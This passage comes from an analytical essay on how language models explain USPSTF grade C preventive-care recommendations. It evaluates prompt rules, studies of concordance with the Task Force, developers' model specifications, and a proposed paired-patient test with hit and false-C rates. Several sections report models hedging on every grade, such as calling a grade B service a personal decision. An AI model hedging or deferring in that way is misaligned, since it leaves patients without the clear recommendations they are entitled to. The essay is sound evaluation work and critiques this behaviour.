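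Age rules can do the same. In a survey of 125 clinicians about PSA testing, two thirds had an age at which they typically stopped recommending it. About half of those clinicians stopped at 75, roughly a quarter at 70, and a fifth after 80. A clinician who followed such a rule strictly would give the same advice to a healthy man and a seriously ill man of the same age. Because the cutoffs differ, two healthy men of 72 could also get opposite advice from different clinicians.

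Matching the average clinician is therefore a low standard for a model, at least for explaining the choice. Clinicians know things about their patients that a chatbot doesn't, and they can examine them and arrange follow-up, but they often lack time. In the same PSA survey, 66 percent agreed that they kept screening some patients partly because explaining why to stop takes longer than ordering another test. A model can write that explanation in seconds, and a patient can read it before the appointment.

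## Writing grade C into a model's instructions and tests

Developers can tell a model how to answer questions about preventive care, either during training or in the instructions that an app sends with each question. Anyone can quickly check whether an answer follows a short rule, but several short rules that sound right would leave out grade C's advice to offer a service selectively.

### Plausible rules that lose the grade

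The instruction "Recommend what the Task Force recommends" does not separate grade C from grades A and B. The definitions of all three grades begin with "The USPSTF recommends", and only the words after that distinguish C. A model that checks whether the Task Force recommends a grade C service will find that it does, and may tell everyone in the group to have it. The Task Force's suggestions for practice have the same problem, since the entries for all three grades begin with "Offer or provide this service".

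The instruction "Recommend services graded A or B" avoids the problem by naming the grades. A developer could easily take this rule from the Affordable Care Act, which uses the same cutoff for free coverage. But the rule treats a C as a recommendation against the service. A model following it would tell a healthy 78-year-old who has never been screened for colorectal cancer that screening isn't recommended for her, although she is among the people her age most likely to benefit.

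The most cautious-sounding instruction, "Always defer to the patient and doctor," makes every grade sound like a C. Even for an actual grade C, the answer is incomplete because the model never tells the patient that the benefit is small.

A developer might try to fix these rules by combining them, so that the model recommends A and B services and leaves the rest to the patient and doctor. That would get grade C roughly right, but the model would give the same answer for the 22 D recommendations and the 58 I statements, so only 8 of the 88 decisions it left to the patient and doctor would be grade C.

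| Rule | A | B | C | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend what the Task Force recommends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Recommend services graded A or B | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Always defer to the patient and doctor | Up to you | Up to you | Up to you | Up to you | Up to you |
| Recommend A and B, otherwise defer | Yes | Yes | Up to you | Up to you | Up to you |

The USPSTF procedure manual could also mislead a developer, because it describes recommendations as covering services that "should or should not be routinely offered". This description leaves out services that clinicians should offer to only some people.

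### A rule with five outcomes

A better rule has to settle which grade applies before it tells the model what to do. Task Force recommendations cover only people without signs or symptoms of the condition, so a man with blood in his stool needs a diagnosis, and the screening grade doesn't apply to him. A draft could read:

> Check that the person has no symptoms of the condition. Find out the age, sex and risk factors that decide the grade, and ask about any that are missing. Look up the Task Force's current grade for that group and the year it was issued. Then follow the table row for that grade. If the recommendation statement has a more specific instruction, follow that instead.

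| Grade | Advice | Benefit to report | What to discuss with a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Have the service | Substantial, with high certainty | How to arrange it, and any unusual reason to avoid it |
| B | Have the service | Moderate with high certainty, or moderate to substantial with moderate certainty | How to arrange it, and any unusual reason to avoid it |
| C | Suits some people in the group; explain which | Small, with moderate or high certainty | Whether the benefit is worth the harms for this person |
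| D | Advise against it | None, or smaller than the harms | Any reason the person still wants it |
| I | No recommendation either way | Unknown | Whether to have it despite the uncertainty |

The advice is the same for A and B, so a patient can tell them apart only by the reported benefit. The reported benefit also distinguishes a C from an I, which a patient could otherwise confuse because neither comes with a plain yes or no. The model can mention a clinician under any grade, but it has to give a different reason for the visit for each grade.

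Suppose a 70-year-old asks, "Should I have a scan for an aortic aneurysm?" The scan has four different grades, and the question doesn't show which one applies. Under the draft rule, the model first asks about symptoms, sex, smoking and family history. The person turns out to be a man without symptoms who has never smoked and whose father had an aneurysm, so the grade is C. The model might then reply:

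> The scan is a reasonable choice for you, though not every man your age needs one. In 2019 the US Preventive Services Task Force gave it a grade C for men aged 65 to 75 who have never smoked, which means the Task Force is moderately certain that the average benefit is small. Your father's aneurysm makes you about twice as likely to have one, which is a reason to have the scan. The main reason against it is that it can find an aneurysm that would never have burst, and you might then face years of monitoring or a risky operation. Would you accept an operation if a doctor advised it? If not, the scan would be much less useful to you.

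A man who has smoked should instead hear that the Task Force recommends the scan, and a woman with the same family history should hear that nobody knows whether it would do her more good than harm.

The case also exposes a gap in the draft rule, which doesn't require counts, so the reply calls the benefit small without giving one. A developer should add a line requiring benefits and harms to be given as counts over a stated period. The instruction to follow the individual statement also matters, because the table alone doesn't include the Task Force's advice against PSA testing for a man who expresses no preference.

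A model may not follow such a rule reliably, but a vaguer instruction from Maida and colleagues made GPT-5.2's wording match endoscopy guidelines much more closely.

### What developers' published rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. Two of them are faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The other three, which matter more for a grade C, are honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

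According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. This differs from the uncertainty behind a grade. A model can have high confidence that PSA testing has a grade C while the Task Force is only moderately certain of the benefit. If the model reports only its own confidence, the patient doesn't learn how good the evidence is. The superseded October 2025 version of the Model Spec also focused on the model's own reliability. It listed expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need for informed decisions among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025).

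Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and says it wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. This value suits a grade C well, but a developer could also cite it to defend Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer about breastfeeding counseling, which called a grade B service a personal decision.

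Care includes following relevant professional norms, and a model could treat the Task Force's grades as one of them. But it would have to infer this, and the American Cancer Society's guideline is also a professional norm.

The five values are therefore compatible with a faithful answer about a grade C service, but they don't tell a model how to distinguish a C from a B or an I, because they apply equally to all three. One of the Spec's defaults is also hard to apply here. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A man who asks "Should I have a PSA test?" may be asking the model to take a side, or may only want to know what the test involves.

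Good examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples several considerations point to the same answer, so they teach little about hard cases. A useful example for preventive care would show the same question from two people, one for whom the service is graded B and one for whom it is graded C. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so even a perfect example would not guarantee the intended behavior.

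Two other changes at OpenAI could help models find the right grade. In August, the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That guidance would apply to a man of 60 who writes, "Since the Task Force advises against PSA tests, can I skip mine?" In November, OpenAI began offering app developers versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A model that finds the current statement still has to put the grade into words, so developers would also need a rule like the draft above. They can add one themselves, because the Spec ranks developers' instructions above users' requests, within limits that OpenAI sets.

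Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It plays a central part in their training, and Anthropic wants all its other guidance to be consistent with it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Good character might lead a model to be honest about a small benefit, but it can't provide the fact that aneurysm screening is graded C for some men and B for others. A rule about the USPSTF's letter grades would fit better in more specific guidance.

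Tests that score health answers with rubrics, or checklists, could come closer to separating the grades because each item can be specific, but this depends on the items. An item that gives points for any referral to a healthcare professional, like the one in the InfiMed-ORBIT example, would score the same sentence equally for an A, a C and an I. The proposed rubric for clinical reasoning is better at separating a C from an I, since an answer must distinguish what is established from what is not to get a full score. It would not necessarily separate a C from a B, because the benefit can be equally well established for both and differ only in size.

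### Four kinds of prompt

In 2026, Johnson and Gaissmaier tested whether the wording of a prompt could make models agree with the Task Force more often. They had three leading models rewrite their basic prompt, which asked for non-binding advice, in three styles. One style included examples, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third gave the model a role. Each style had three rewrites, and each of the ten tested models received 426 prompts per style.

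They also tried a follow-up prompt, which showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to clarify or to give "more-definitive information". The table compares these with the basic prompt and the bare question. The average is the mean of the ten models' concordance rates:

| Prompt | Answers that hedged | Average concordance | Best concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with disclaimer | 84.7% | 67.6% | 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
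| Bare question | 50.8% | 69.8% | 87.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Follow-up | 64.7% | 70.1% | 90.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Role | 68.8% | 75.8% | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Step-by-step | 72.3% | 81.4% | 96.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| With examples | 98.1% | 69.5% | 86.2% (GPT-5.5) |

Step-by-step prompts raised concordance for all ten models. GPT-4.1 gained the most, going from 60.4 to 83.9 percent, close to the 85.9 percent it scored in 2025 when it only had to name the letter grade. But almost three quarters of the answers still contained hedging.

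Examples had almost no effect on average concordance and raised hedging to 98 percent. This is likely because models copy the style of the examples they see, and examples written by other models may well have contained hedging. If so, a developer who wants to teach grade C by example needs to include examples of the other grades too. A model that saw only grade C answers, even well-written ones, might tell pregnant women that syphilis screening, which is grade A, depends on their values.

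The follow-up prompt carries the opposite risk. Asking for more definite information is sensible when the model has hedged about a grade A service, but after a good answer about a grade C service, it could push the model into a yes or no that the Task Force never gave.

### Higher concordance without better grade C answers

Overall concordance is a poor measure of how well models handle grade C because so few recommendations have that grade. With the basic prompt, the ten models matched the Task Force in 75 of 79 answers about grade C services. If the other four had matched, the overall rate would have risen only from 67.7 to 68.0 percent. Nearly all of the large gain from step-by-step prompts must therefore have come from other grades.

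The overall gain could even hide a decline on grade C. GPT-5.5's score of 96.0 percent represents 404 matches in 421 answers, which leaves 17 mismatches. With three step-by-step versions of each question, 24 of its answers were about grade C services. All 17 mismatches could in principle be among those 24, in which case GPT-5.5 would have failed on most grade C answers while getting the highest score in the study. That is very unlikely, but the overall score can't rule it out. Johnson and Gaissmaier have published their data, so other researchers could count the mismatches by grade.

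The rater's leniency is also a problem. Johnson and Gaissmaier observe that a model asked only whether two texts match often accepts pairs that it would tell apart if given finer categories. They compare this to surveys, where the number of answer options can change what people report. A test of grade C needs finer categories and questions that force the model to distinguish between grades.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

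One way to do this is to ask about two patients who differ in a single fact that changes the grade. If the model gives both the same advice, at least one of the answers is wrong, however well each reads on its own. The Task Force's recommendations supply several such pairs:

| Service | First patient | Second patient | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal screening | Aged 70 | Aged 78 | A and C |
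| Aneurysm scan | Man of 70 who has smoked | Man of 70 who has never smoked | B and C |
| Statin | Smoker of 55 with a ten-year risk of 12% | Smoker of 55 with a ten-year risk of 8% | B and C |
| Counseling on sun exposure | Fair-skinned, aged 22 | Fair-skinned, aged 30 | B and C |
| PSA test | Man of 68 | Man of 72 | C and D |
| Aneurysm scan | Man of 70 who has never smoked and whose brother had an aneurysm | Woman of 70 with the same history | C and I |

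The last pair is especially useful because models have had the most trouble with I statements. The man and the woman give the model the same smoking and family history, but the Task Force has estimated the benefit only for the man.

The mix of services in a test also affects the score. In Johnson and Gaissmaier's 2026 results, models matched the Task Force in 71.5 percent of answers about screening and 66.4 percent of answers about counseling, but in only 3 of 39 answers about recommendations that combined counseling, medication and screening. A test of only cancer screening questions would probably overstate how often models match the Task Force, and it would miss the grade C services that consist of counseling.

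Some pairs should also differ in a fact that does not change the grade. For example, colorectal screening has an A at both 62 and 70. A model that becomes more hesitant with each year of age might pass the comparison between 70 and 78 by luck, but it would fail the one between 62 and 70.

Each patient should then appear in three versions: one who states no preference, one who cares most about avoiding the disease, and one who cares most about avoiding the harms of the service. The advice to the last two should usually differ for a grade C service but rarely for a grade A service. A model that simply agrees with the user would give them different advice for both grades. The version without a preference tests whether the model applies the Task Force's default for PSA testing and doesn't invent one for colorectal screening.

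### Scoring by clinicians

Two clinicians should separately read each answer and choose the grade it seems to convey, without knowing which model wrote it or which grade applies. The specialists who judged GPT-5.2's endoscopy answers did know which grade applied. Before the clinicians read the answers, someone should remove any letter grades or quotations from the Task Force.

After that, they would see the official grade and score each part of the answer from 0 to 2, such as the size of the benefit, the certainty, the harms and the conclusion. For the benefit of a grade C service, a missing or wrong statement would score 0, "some benefit" would score 1, and describing the benefit as small with a correct count would score 2. The standard has to change with the grade, or a model could gain points by treating every service as a C. For example, a conclusion that depends on the patient's values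 would score 2 for a C and 0 for an A. Raters should not mark a model down for adding that the American Cancer Society disagrees, as long as the answer also states the Task Force's position correctly.

This test is small enough for clinicians to rate. The six pairs make 12 patients, so with three versions of each and three runs per version, a model would produce 108 answers. If each answer took two minutes to rate, a clinician would need less than four hours per model. Clinicians will sometimes disagree, so the results should report how often. A language model could take over the rating once it agrees with the clinicians about as often as they agree with each other.

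### Hits and false Cs

The clinicians' guesses make it possible to calculate two rates that concordance runs together:

Hit rate = answers about C services that raters read as C ÷ all answers about C services

False-C rate = answers about other grades that raters read as C ÷ all answers about other grades

Suppose a larger version of the test has 200 questions, 40 for each grade. All the numbers in this table are invented:

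| Model (invented) | C answers read as C | Hit rate | Other answers read as C | False-C rate | Grade read correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges about everything | 40 of 40 | 100% | 160 of 160 | 100% | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Same model, told to be definite | 10 of 40 | 25% | 8 of 160 | 5% | 154 of 200 (77%) |
| Tells the grades apart | 34 of 40 | 85% | 16 of 160 | 10% | 170 of 200 (85%) |

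Telling the first model to be definite nearly quadruples its overall score, but it now conveys only a quarter of the grade C recommendations. Both measures are needed, because the overall score alone would make the new instruction look like a success and the hit rate alone would favor the model that hedges about everything.

Subtracting the false-C rate from the hit rate gives a fairer comparison. The first model scores 0 points, the second 20 and the third 75. Any model whose style doesn't depend on the grade will score about zero, whether it always hedges or never does. Johnson and Gaissmaier's 94.9 percent concordance on grade C resembles a hit rate, but their match score has no equivalent of the false-C rate.

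Grade C is so rare that even a low false-C rate can make most apparent Cs wrong. If the third model answered one question about each of the 142 recommendations, it would convey about 7 of the 8 real Cs and present about 13 of the other 134 as Cs. A patient who read one of its answers as a C would be wrong about two times in three. The false-C rate would have to fall to about 5 percent for most of those readings to be correct.

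Researchers should also report which grades the false Cs come from, since the consequences differ. A patient who mistakes a B for a C may skip a service that the Task Force recommends for everyone in the group. A patient who mistakes an I for a C may believe that experts have measured a benefit when they have not.
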